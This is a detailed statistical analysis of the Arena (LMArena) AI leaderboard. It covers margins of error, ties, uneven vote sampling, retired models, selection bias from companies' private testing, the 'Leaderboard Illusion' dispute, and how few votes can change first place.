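The usual 5% error rate applies to a single look at the results. Arena's readers check them repeatedly, and the answer can change between checks, as it did for Carbon and Neon. On 18 November, Arena had Carbon 8 points ahead of Neon, less than Carbon's own margin of error. In that week's table, the lead was 14 points. In the IT之家 table for the following week, Neon appeared under a different reasoning setting with a score of 1512 ±8, and Carbon led by 15 ±12.8 points. Holm's procedure, which had left the two tied a week earlier, now puts Carbon ahead.

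Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the accumulating results 200 times in each run, using methods designed to have a 5% error rate when results are checked once. In 30% to 51% of the runs, at least one check wrongly ranked one model above another.

Their simulation scored models on common test questions, so those percentages aren't estimates for Arena, but the same problem arises there. A company that waits for a week when its lead exceeds the margin will find one more often than you'd expect from the 5%. Khosravi and Huo's method stays valid however often people look, but it doesn't cover battles. They point to a 2026 method by Gu and colleagues that does. It corrects for every ordered pair of models, which for Arena's full text list would mean 181,902 tests.

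### Why ties don't form neat groups

In the November table, a single test can't separate Carbon from Argon (a gap of 7 ±11.2) or Argon from Neon (7 ±10.3), but it does separate Carbon from Neon. These results are consistent because "tied" here only means that the gap is too small to detect with the votes collected, and two such gaps can add up to one that is large enough to detect.

Even if model A ties with B and B ties with C, A may still beat C, so nobody can reliably divide a leaderboard into groups where models tie within a group and differ between groups.

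Khosravi and Huo use tiers instead. The first tier contains every model that no other model has been shown to beat. A model in the second tier has been shown to lose to at least one other model. A model in the third tier is below a chain of two models, each shown to beat the next one down, and so on. With a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs in the November top ten, the first tier contains Carbon, Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder, and the second contains the six Anthropic models. Neon and Muse Wonder are in the first tier because no model has been shown to beat them, but neither has been shown to beat any of the six models in the second.

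### From shared first places to a single leader

Before late 2025, the site showed only the best rank in each model's spread, so several models could share first place. News reports often ignored this. In March 2024, Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported that Claude 3 Opus had pushed GPT-4 to second place, but the article's table showed a three-way tie for first between Claude 3 Opus (1253 points) and two versions of GPT-4 (1251 and 1248).

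A 2-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.3%. The margin of error on that lead is nearly 5 points, by the vote-count rule from the previous section. Claude 3 Opus was probably ahead, with odds of about four to one, but the table wasn't enough to conclude that GPT-4 had fallen to second place. The article mentioned that the scores were very close.

Further down the same table, two models shared eighth place and the next was ranked ninth, where a sports table would have ranked it tenth. Under the site's rule, it was ninth because only eight of the nine models above it were clearly better. The ninth-place model was tied with one of the two models in eighth place and behind the other, although those two were tied with each other.

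The same thing happened in November 2024. The Decoder ran the headline *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings*, but reported in the article that the model shared first place with GPT-4o and won 50% of the battles between them.

The shared ranks were also flawed because a model could rank higher by having fewer votes. Few votes give a model a wide interval, which makes it hard to show that another model beats it. A text ranking from LMArena (2025), dated 9 November, had twelve models in first place. The last of them scored 1440 ±29 from 376 votes, while the next model scored 1439 ±13 from 1,962 votes and was ranked second. The leader's interval started at 1455, which was above the upper end for the model with 1,962 votes (1452) but below the upper end for the model with 376 votes (1469).

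LMArena then replaced the shared rank with two figures. The raw rank sorts models by score and gives each a different number, and the rank spread shows each model's best and worst plausible ranks. LMArena called the new method more neutral because it gives the worst rank as much weight as the best. In its example, four models had spreads that included rank 1, and LMArena named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best estimate of the true leader.

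The change helps well-measured models, but it makes a tie easier to miss. A model with very few votes can still lead, and it is now the only one ranked 1. In an Arena table from 23 December 2025, the leader had 1513 ±34 points from 326 votes, with a rank spread of 1 to 13. Readers who see the spread can tell how uncertain that first place is, but it is often left out. IT之家's weekly tables include margins but no spreads. Arena's front page on 22 November 2026 described Carbon as "7 points above rank 2" and gave neither a margin nor a spread.

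Shared ranks haven't disappeared elsewhere. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another leaderboard based on human votes, listed two models in first place in early 2026.

### Several entries from one company

Arena ranks entries, and one company can have many. In the November top ten, Anthropic has six entries, Google three and Meta one. Some entries are the same model with different settings. On Arena's list of 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 is seventh with high reasoning and thirteenth without that setting, and Opus 4.7 is tenth with it and fourteenth without.

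Each added entry moves every entry below it down a place. Muse Wonder fell from third to fourth the week Neon arrived, although its score stayed at 1511. A week later, Neon's new setting took third place and the old one left the top ten. If Arena had kept both, Muse Wonder would probably have dropped to fifth without any change in voters' opinion of it.

Farther down, the effect is larger. In the mid-November table, OpenAI's best model was 23rd, but OpenAI was fifth among companies because only four others had a model above it.

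Rank spreads grow in the same way. Muse Wonder's worst rank in the table for 16 to 22 November is 9, because eight other models have intervals that reach above the lower end of Muse Wonder's interval. Five of the eight are from Anthropic and three are from Google. If each company could enter only its best model, Muse Wonder's worst rank in this group would be 3.

Grouping models by company can also strengthen a claim about first place. We can't tell from the votes whether Carbon or Argon is better, but Google makes both. Carbon leads Muse Wonder, the highest-ranked model from another company, by 16 ±11.7 points, and Argon leads it by 9 ±7.8. Correcting for comparisons with two rival companies, Meta and Anthropic, raises the margin of error on Carbon's lead to 13.3, which is still smaller than the 16-point lead. The November table is therefore much stronger evidence that a Google model is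 first than that Carbon is.

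## How uneven vote counts affect new and dominant models

Carbon's small vote count limits how certain its lead over any other model can be. The many votes for Claude Opus 4.6 hardly help. Even if Arena knew Opus 4.6's score exactly, the margin of error on the gap between the two models would still be ±10, because Carbon's own score is that uncertain.

Uneven voting also has effects that don't show in the vote counts. Battles against much weaker opponents add little information about how strong a model is. And if a single number can't fully describe a model's strength, the model's score depends partly on which opponents it faced.

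### How new scores settle

Arena added Gemini 4 Argon to its text ranking on 30 September 2026. In the table for 5 to 11 October from IT之家 (2026), Argon was first with 4,892 votes, while two entries for Opus 4.6 had about 80,000 each. The table below shows Argon and some other recent entries in the weekly tables from IT之家 (2026) for mid-November and IT之家 for the week after, with vote counts in brackets.

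| Ranking | Model | 5–11 October | 9–15 November | 16–22 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1525 ±9 (4,892) | 1522 ±5 (20,779) | 1520 ±5 (27,193) |
| Text | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±8 (6,272) | 1507 ±6 (15,793) | 1506 ±6 (18,286) |
| Web development | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1813 ±15 (2,294) | 1815 ±12 (4,208) | 1819 ±11 (4,952) |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | – | 1838 ±21 (1,215) | 1824 ±16 (2,042) |
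| Image generation | Gemini Nano Banana 2.1 | 1328 ±9 (5,310) | 1327 ±9 (4,961) | 1305 ±5 (45,471) |
| Video | Flux 3 Video | 1493 ±17 (1,302) | 1491 ±17 (1,314) | 1458 ±9 (30,913) |

Argon lost 5 points and Fable 5.2 lost 14. Both drops are within the models' initial margins of error, so neither is evidence that the model got worse or that voters changed their minds.

There is a stricter check. The later score reuses the earlier votes, so the two scores share some of their luck and should differ less than two independent scores would. If votes of the same kind keep arriving, the margin on the change is roughly

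√(earlier margin² − later margin²)

This gives 7.5 points for Argon, well above its 5-point drop. For Fable 5.2 it gives 13.6 points, so close to the 14-point drop that rounding in the printed margins could change whether the drop exceeds the limit.

A new model's lead is also easy to overinterpret. In its first week, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 23 ±24 points according to the formula for gaps, which is a tie, but IT之家 described the lead as a clear advantage. A week later, the lead was 5 ±19 points.

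Unlike the others, the models in the last two rows fell by far more than the formula allows. Nano Banana 2.1 lost 22 points, against a limit of 7.5, and Flux 3 Video lost 33, against a limit of 14.4. Their vote counts had barely changed since early October, then rose by about 40,500 and 29,600 in one week. No other model in both image tables gained more than about 9,200 votes that week, and no other count in the video tables changed. So the extra votes probably didn't all come from that week's battles, and Arena may have added votes that it had collected earlier.

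It isn't clear why those votes were less favourable. One possibility is that a new entry's first votes come from an unrepresentative group of users. When Arena revised the score of another image model, GPT Image 2, in May 2026, it said the new score reflected its full user base. According to the same changelog, in July Arena limited Claude Fable 5's record on four rankings to votes cast from 1 July onward. A new entry's margin of error covers only random variation among the votes counted so far, and Arena can change which votes it counts.

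### Why easy wins add little

A model that wins 95% of its battles against an opponent leads by about 512 points. Each of those battles adds 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to the information about the gap, while a battle between equals adds 0.25, about five times as much. The margin of error on the gap is therefore ±49 points after 1,000 lopsided battles, compared with ±22 after 1,000 even ones.

The reason is that when one model is much stronger than the other, a large change in strength barely changes the results. If the stronger model won 97% of the time instead of 95%, its lead would be 92 points larger, but it would win only two more battles in every hundred. Between evenly matched models, two more wins in every hundred correspond to about 14 points.

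Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, approximate a score's variance as 1 divided by the information from all of the model's battles. Take a leader with 1,000 battles against an equal rival and 3,000 against models that it beats 95% of the time. The rival contributes 250 to the total and the weaker models 142.5, for a margin of about ±17 points. If all 4,000 battles had been even, the margin would be ±11. A quarter of the battles supplies nearly two thirds of the information. (This treats the opponents' scores as known, so the real margins would be somewhat wider.)

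A wide margin of error doesn't put a dominant model's first place in doubt, though. A model that wins 95 of 100 battles leads its opponent by about 512 ±156 points, so it is clearly better even though the size of its lead is uncertain. The order is harder to determine when two models both dominate the field and rarely meet each other. If each has fought 1,000 battles against the same weak opponent and won 95% of them, the gap between the two is uncertain by ±70 points. If they had fought 1,000 battles against each other, the uncertainty would be ±22 points.

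Arena's text ranking is far from this situation. Carbon's expected win rate against the model in 22nd place is about 56%, so a battle between them is almost as informative as an even one. Scores in web development are more spread out. Fable 5.2 would beat the 30th-placed model about 74% of the time, and such a battle carries about three quarters of the information of an even one. For current leaders, the number of battles matters much more than how lopsided they are.

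### When the score depends on the opponents

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, it wouldn't matter whom a model met, apart from the precision. Any mix of opponents would lead to the same score in the end. If the model is only approximate, the mix can decide who comes first. Suppose three AI models have these results:

| Pair | Result | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 55% | 1,000 |
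| A against C | A wins 55% | 100 |
| B against C | B wins 70% | 100 |

An ordinary fit puts A ahead of B by 28 ±21 points, which looks like a significant lead. But if every pair had the same number of battles, with the same win rates, B would lead A by 12 points. With equal counts, the fit ranks models by total wins. Per 100 battles in each pairing, A would have 55 + 55 = 110 wins and B would have 45 + 70 = 115.

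Inverse weighting gets the second answer from the first set of votes by dividing each battle's weight by the probability that the site picks that pair. Here ten of every twelve battles are between A and B, and each of the other two pairs gets one. A battle between A and C therefore counts ten times as much as one between A and B, and all three pairs end up with the same total weight. Chiang and colleagues chose this method because they wanted the scores to describe a site where every pairing is equally common.

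The weighted ranking isn't obviously better, since it puts A second even though A beats both of its rivals head to head. But the weights let a site show some models more often without changing what their scores mean.

The weights also make the estimate noisier. In the example, the two rare pairs have a sixth of the battles but now get two thirds of the weight, and the margin on the gap between A and B grows from ±21 to ±35. B's 12-point lead is well within that margin. If one number per model was already enough to describe the results, the weights add noise without improving the estimate.

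Arena now applies such weights. When it introduced the improved version in July 2025, it warned that the wider intervals would produce more ties. LMArena says that Arena-Rank, the code Arena still uses, has the weights built in, and the April 2026 policy confirms them.

Arena goes further in its policy, promising that scores stay unbiased however the site sets its sampling probabilities. This claim is too strong because the derivation by Chiang and colleagues assumes that every pair of models always has some minimum chance of being sampled. The 427 models on the text list form 90,951 pairs, and many of those models were probably never on the site at the same time. Weighting can make rare pairings count for more, but it can't supply results for pairings that never happened.

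### The dispute over who gets the battles

The best-known criticism of Arena's sampling is by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and calculated what share of each day's battles each model took part in. For each developer, they reported the highest daily share that any of its models reached: 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller developer.

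The measure probably exaggerates the tenfold difference, but is unlikely to account for all of it. If the battles were spread evenly over three months, there were about 65 a day, and a 34% share would be 22 battles. The highest of many small daily samples tends to be high partly by luck, especially for a developer with many models. The measure also describes only one peak day, which may have been a launch day.

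Singh and colleagues also used the site's public statistics to estimate each developer's share of all battle data since January 2024. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights had 29.7% between them, and another 41 that the team classed as fully open source had 8.9%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected to the last figure, which it quoted as 8.8%. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the calculation had left out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma. The two groups that Singh and colleagues list add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models to call "open".

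LMArena didn't deny the uneven sampling either. It replied that the best models appear more often, whoever made them, because this makes the site better for users, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. This explanation is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing similarly rated models from large and small developers, which LMArena didn't do in its reply. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to send votes where they would reduce uncertainty most, as the 2024 paper had proposed.

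Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena was defending its product, and several of the critics work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. They disclose this and say that the study began when one of those models seemed to get too few battles.

Extra battles directly narrow the interval around a first-place model's score, but the weights are meant to keep them from raising the score itself. Singh and colleagues worry more about an indirect effect, because a developer whose models appear in more battles also receives more user prompts and can train on them.

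LMArena has since changed its rules. Its older policy favoured models with high scores or wide intervals. Under the April 2026 policy, a public model's chance of being picked is "typically uniform", but new or leading models get more battles. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models can take part in up to 80% of battles.

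The weekly tables give a rough check of this in practice. Between the tables for 9 to 15 and 16 to 22 November, Argon gained 6,414 text votes. Seven other models, made by Meta, Anthropic, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, each gained between about 1,900 and 3,500. The three Chinese companies' models gained about as many votes as Anthropic's, although they ranked well below them. Argon's larger gain fits the rule about new or leading models. These figures cover only one week, and IT之家 lists only the top ten and some Chinese models, so small developers' models near the bottom may still gain far fewer votes.

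Carbon, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were the four models in the top ten that gained no votes. Their counts fell slightly, perhaps because Arena removed some votes in later checks. This hardly matters for Fable 5 and the two Opus models, which have more than 45,000 votes each. But unless Carbon starts collecting votes again, the margin of error on the gap between Carbon and Argon can't fall below about ±10, however many votes Argon gets.

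### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that most public models on the site had almost stopped appearing in battles. Between early March and late April 2025, 205 of 243 had a sampling rate close to zero, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share was high for every kind of model but higher for open ones, at 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for models with downloadable weights and 89% for fully open-source models.

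The policy at the time allowed the site to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three companies offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the rule, because it was unclear whether one condition was enough and whose prices counted. They also found retired models that didn't seem to meet it.

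In its reply, LMArena didn't dispute the count of 205, and it promised to explain retirement more clearly and mark the affected models. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. The grounds for retirement are about as loose as before. Arena may retire a model if it is no longer publicly available, if its series has a newer version, or if several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models. Arena gives these only as examples and reserves the right to decide.

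A new model can't battle one that has been retired, so their scores have to be compared through other models, and each step adds error. Suppose that all the models are equally strong. With 1,000 direct battles, the gap between two models' scores has a margin of error of ±22 points. If the two never met but each fought 1,000 battles against the same third model, the margin is ±30. If they are linked by a chain of two other models, with 1,000 battles at each step, it is ±37.

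Having many shared opponents makes up for this. With ten shared opponents, and 1,000 battles between each of them and each of the two models, the margin falls to ±10, which is better than the direct comparison. So retiring models does little harm as long as many others stay long enough to meet both the old entries and the new ones. If a site retires most of a generation at once, the comparison between old and new models depends on the few that remain.

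If no model in one group has ever faced a model in another, the votes contain no information about how the groups compare, so the models can't be reliably ranked in one list. Singh and colleagues warned that Arena's practice of retiring models could lead to this but didn't show that it had happened. In a simulation with seven models and 2,000 battles, they got the right ranking when any two models could meet. When they allowed only some pairings, the top three models were still ranked correctly, but the bottom four were in the wrong order.

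Another of their simulations tested the effect of changing prompts. Four models were compared in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D was removed halfway through, two models ended up lower than if it had stayed, and two ended up higher. A swing that large is unlikely between leading chatbots, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure its size on Arena. Arena's prompts do change, though. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

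Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested how a missing model affects the ranking, using a public set of 57,477 real Arena votes on 64 models. They estimated which model's absence would change the ranking most, deleted all of its battles, and fitted the scores again. The deleted model had taken part in 6.2% of the battles. Without it, 28 of the other 63 models changed places, one of them by 10, and the researchers counted five changes in the top ten.

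The overall order changed little. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how far two rankings agree on the order of each pair of models, fell by 0.03. With 63 models there are 1,953 pairs, so only about 29 of them switched order. One model that drops 10 places accounts for 10 of those switches and moves 10 others up by one. The effect also varied between rankings. In a set of votes on models that answer questions about images, deleting the most influential model removed 14.1% of the battles but moved only two other models, by at most two places.

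The test is also harsher than what Arena does. Oyarhoseini and colleagues present it as a model of retirement, but Arena keeps a retired model's old battles in the fit and only stops adding new ones. Their figures better describe what would happen if Arena deleted all of a model's battles. They also chose the worst case in each data set and counted changes in the top ten rather than in first place.

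The best predictor of a model's influence was the number of battles it had been in, with a correlation of about 0.4 across the seven data sets, two of which were about sports. This makes sense because a model with many battles connects many others. It also means that showing leading models more often creates the entries whose absence would most affect the leaderboard.

Carbon is in a similar position to a retired model, even though it leads the list. Neon first appeared in the table after Carbon's vote count had stopped growing. Unless Arena paired the two while testing them under code names, Carbon's 14-point lead over Neon comes entirely from battles against other models. If Neon would do better or worse against Carbon than the scores predict, the weights can't correct for that, because there are no battles between the two to weight.

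## How choosing the best of many entries inflates a top score

A score picked because it was the highest of several tends to be too high. Statisticians call this error selection bias, or the winner's curse.

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 1500. It tests them on Arena under code names, and each collects about 5,700 votes. By the vote-count rule, each score has a margin of ±9 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will be about 1507 on average. The company releases the version with that score, although it is no better than the other nine.

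The ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for choosing the best of several versions. A single version has a 2.5% chance of scoring so high that its whole interval lies above its true score. With ten versions, the chance that this happens to the highest scorer is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. The general reason, according to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), is that we are most likely to pick a candidate when its score happens to be unusually high.

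The table shows by how many points, on average, the best score exceeds the true score if all the versions are equally good and there are no ties.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 5,700 votes each | Chance that the winner's interval is entirely too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 22% |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 9 | 50% |
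| 50 | 25 | 14 | 10 | 72% |

More votes make the error smaller, but they don't change the last column, because the interval shrinks at the same rate.

### What fresh votes do

If the company throws away the test votes and scores the winner only on new ones, the bias disappears. The new votes are independent of the earlier luck, so the score averages 1500 again.

If the new votes are added to the old ones, the bias shrinks but doesn't disappear, because the combined score is roughly an average of the old and new scores, weighted by votes. The 7-point error falls to 3.5 points after 5,700 new votes and to 1.8 after 17,100 new votes. The margin of error falls more slowly, from 9 points to 6.4 and then 4.5, so the bias also shrinks relative to the margin. If a model stops collecting votes, the error in its score stops shrinking.

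### Luck and real improvement

Real versions of a model usually differ, and then picking the highest scorer also picks a better model. If the true scores follow a normal curve, the winner's lead over the average version splits into a real part and a lucky part in proportion to the two variances:

lucky share = (standard error)² / ((standard error)² + (true spread)²)

The true spread here is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores. With ten versions and a standard error of 4.6, the results are:

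| True spread | Winner's average lead over the average version | Real part | Lucky part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 31.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |

The more the versions differ in quality, the more a company gains from testing many of them, and the smaller the share of that gain that comes from error in the score.

Testing many versions and releasing only the best can be unfair to a competitor. Suppose company A's versions are on average 10 points worse than company B's, and the true quality of each company's versions has a spread of 10 points. A tests ten and releases the best, while B releases one without testing. On average, A's released model will be about 4 points better than B's and score about 7 points higher. The leaderboard is right to put A's model first, but B might have had an even better one among its own candidates. Singh and colleagues simulated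 a similar case, in which the weaker family of models overtook the stronger one through private testing.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues wanted to find out who was testing unreleased models, so in the battles they collected in early 2025, they asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models on the main ranking to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta ran its tests just before releasing Llama 4. The team also found 16 more Meta models on the ranking for questions about images. The evidence for some models is thin, since seven of Meta's 27 were identified from four answers or fewer. The team also never saw the private scores, so it couldn't check whether Meta released its highest-scoring model or how much Meta gained by choosing.

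They estimated the possible gain with a simulation instead. They gave the versions different true strengths around an average of 1200, generated battles, fitted scores to the results and recorded the highest. With 20 versions, the best score rose by about 50 points, but the paper's summary of that section gives about 100 points with ten versions. The two figures can't both come from the same normal curve, because the first implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

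In its reply, LMArena objected to the 100-point figure. It said that the original plot drew numbers from a normal curve whose width the critics had chosen arbitrarily, so the result was not evidence about Arena. Its own analysis found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that LMArena simulated identical submissions, starting from real Arena data. It also argues that the critics confused luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

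The two sides' estimates of how much luck alone raises the top score are close. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points in their appendix. Their formula uses an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact average for a normal distribution is 14.3 points. If ties are as common as they were for Carbon, the average falls to about 12.5, close to LMArena's 11.

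Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena mainly about what to call bias. When versions differ in true skill, the appendix adds those differences to the noise and counts the whole gain as selection bias, which it describes as never vanishing. Its example, with a true spread of 20 points and 50 versions that get 3,000 votes each, gives a gain of about 56 points. The exact average gain is about 47 points, of which 43 are real improvement and 4 are luck. LMArena is right that the 43 points are not an error in the score, but Singh and colleagues have a point about fairness if some companies get many more attempts than others.

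But LMArena was too quick to call the effect negligible, because an 11-point boost is larger than Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon. The technical note also assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, while LMArena says in its reply that it used to list privately tested models after 2,000. With 2,000 votes, the best of 50 equal versions would score about 17 points too high before allowing for ties. With 1,000 votes, the current minimum for a listing, it would score about 25 points too high.

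Neither side published the scores of a real company's private versions, which would show how much they typically differ.

### Two tests with real models

In a small experiment on the site in March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them.

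LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the critics had left them out, although LMArena had shared them. The paper now includes them, at roughly ±21 points for each copy. The gap is therefore 17 ±30 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time. LMArena is right that the copies' scores are consistent with each other. But the experiment also shows, as the critics intended, that chance alone can move a model past several others. Always keeping the higher-scoring of two such copies adds about 6 points on average.

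The margins suggest that each copy had only about 1,000 votes. With 3,000 votes, the average gain would be under 4 points.

The other test compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere had considered for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is 38 ±34 points, so the versions probably differ, but the true difference could be from 4 to 72 points. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "extreme ends", and if they chose these two from several scores, the gap is somewhat inflated.

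### Who could test

Singh and colleagues also called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

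Both descriptions are partly right. LMArena had published rules on testing, but a company that read only those rules might not have known that every company could test several versions of a model. In the same reply, LMArena promised to say this explicitly in a future update to the rules, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* did so by the summer of 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case from this period involves a much larger gap than luck could produce. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but a different version, labelled "experimental", took second place on the leaderboard. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site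 and said it would change its policies.

The public votes that Neuhof and Benjamini used include both versions. The experimental one scores about 1070 and the released one about 939, a gap of 131 points, which means the experimental version would win about 68% of battles between the two. Even if each had only 1,000 votes, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±30 points. At that vote count, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 22 points on average, so neither sampling error nor selection can explain the gap.

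The experimental version and the downloadable one must have been substantially different models, at least to Arena's voters. The experimental version's score may have been accurate for the model voters saw, but it was little evidence of how the downloadable model would score. More votes for the experimental version would not have fixed this, because they would only have made its own score more precise.

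### What Arena's rules say now

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025, LMArena instead adopted a "preliminary" mark that applies even if the company tested only one version. LMArena removes the mark once the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the rule gives no number. The mark appeared on the leaderboard later that month, according to Arena's changelog.

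Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the latest version of the policy, keeps this rule. It still lets companies test several versions, as Arena's capacity allows, and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the policy includes neither.

It does close two other gaps. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test, so it can't withdraw a released model whose early votes look bad. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. The April 2026 policy already contained this second rule, which would have covered a case like Maverick's.

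The policy doesn't specify whether the test votes stay in the score once the preliminary tag comes off. If they do, new votes reduce the bias but don't remove it. For example, the best of 50 equally strong versions, each with 3,000 test votes, scores 14 points too high on average. After 2,000 new votes, the number promised in 2025, its score would still be about 9 points too high.

Extra entries can also raise a model's rank even when no one picks the best of them. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added ten copies of another model to a public set of Arena votes, choosing one that the favoured model tends to beat and its rivals tend to lose to. Most of the favoured models rose by one to seven places, and one went from 19th to 4th. An attacker would have trouble doing this on Arena today because, under its current policy, Arena lists only models from their original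 developers and requires public access to each.

### The leader of a public list

Selection bias doesn't require private testing. The leader of a public list is also there because it has the highest of many noisy scores.

For Carbon and Argon, the size of the effect depends on how far apart they really are. If they were equally good, the higher of their two scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Carbon has far fewer votes, so its score would be about 3.6 points too high on average when it came first, compared with only 0.9 points for Argon. If Carbon is really 7 points better, its score is only about 1 point too high on average when it leads. Including Neon and Muse Wonder, which are further behind, would raise these figures slightly.

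On the November list, being first probably inflates Carbon's score by no more than a few points. That is small compared with its ±10 margin of error, but not compared with its 7-point lead. If Google also picked Carbon from several private versions, that selection adds further upward bias.

Selection bias would also produce a drop like Argon's 5-point slide since it led the list in October, although ordinary variation could too.

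### Correcting a winner's score

Economists have the same problem when they pick the best of several policies from trial results. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals that correct for it, and applies them to job-training programs and to neighborhoods with good economic prospects.

The conditional method considers only the cases in which Carbon comes first. In those cases Carbon scores above the runner-up, so the method removes the part of the normal curve for Carbon's score that lies below the runner-up's score. It then uses the rest of the curve to find which true scores are consistent with Carbon's observed score.

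A simplified version of the correction for the November table treats the errors as independent and puts the cutoff at Argon's 1520. This lowers the bottom of Carbon's interval from 1517 to about 1512 and leaves the top at about 1537. The corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, is about 1526, less than a point below the published score.

The method is much less useful when the race is close. If Argon had scored 1526, the lower end of Carbon's interval would fall to about 1431. A far weaker model would very rarely beat 1526, but when it did, it would usually do so by only a point or so. Because the method considers only cases where Carbon wins, a narrow win can't rule out that Carbon is such a model. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that these intervals can be infinitely long when competitors are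 close.

Andrews and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid method. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes it as using the conditional interval when the winner is clear and otherwise falling back on wider intervals that cover all the candidates at once. A Bonferroni correction is one way to get such an interval, and for ten equally good versions with a standard error of 4.6 it gives a margin of about 13 instead of 9. The hybrid's guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over whichever model might have won, but not specifically for the cases in which Carbon wins. Someone who wants to know how good Carbon is needs the stricter guarantee, while the average one is enough for someone who only wants to know how good the top model tends to be.

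Bakshi and colleagues get shorter intervals with the stricter guarantee by choosing winners partly at random. High scorers are still the most likely to win, but a slightly lower scorer is sometimes chosen. In simulated battles with draws, the usual conditional intervals were about twice as long as theirs when the contenders were close, and about 30% longer when they were far apart. A public leaderboard seems unlikely to put a lower-scoring model first at random. The team also leaves comparisons between the winner and the runner-up, which matter most for first place, to future work.

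A simpler option is to split the votes at random, pick the winner with one half and score it with the other. This works for the same reason that collecting fresh votes does, but each half has a margin of error about 41% wider than the full set.

A reader who only wants to choose a model may not need to correct for this inflation. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, found that uncorrected estimates did best when the options differed widely. They also led to the best choices on average, whether the differences were large or small. A correction matters more to someone who wants to know how good the winner is.

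All of these corrections use the losing scores or the underlying votes. Anyone can look up the scores on the public list, but Arena gives the results for private versions only to the company that made them, so outsiders can't correct Carbon's score for versions that Google may have tested and dropped. A score based only on votes cast after the release would avoid the problem, but outsiders can't calculate it because Arena doesn't publish all its votes.

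## How few votes can change first place

Carbon's ±10 margin doesn't show whether first place depends on a few particular votes in Arena's sample. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, developed a check for top-1 robustness, meaning whether the leader stays first without the small set of votes that matters most to its lead. In their most striking case, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped first and second place.

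### How the check works

Nobody could try every possible removal. With 57,477 votes, testing every pair would take about 1.65 billion refits, and there are more than 10^194 ways to remove 57 votes, according to MIT News' *Study*, a February 2026 article about the research. Huang and colleagues take a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and its closest rival, and estimate for each vote how much the gap between the two would change without it.
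3. Remove the votes whose absence would shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit.
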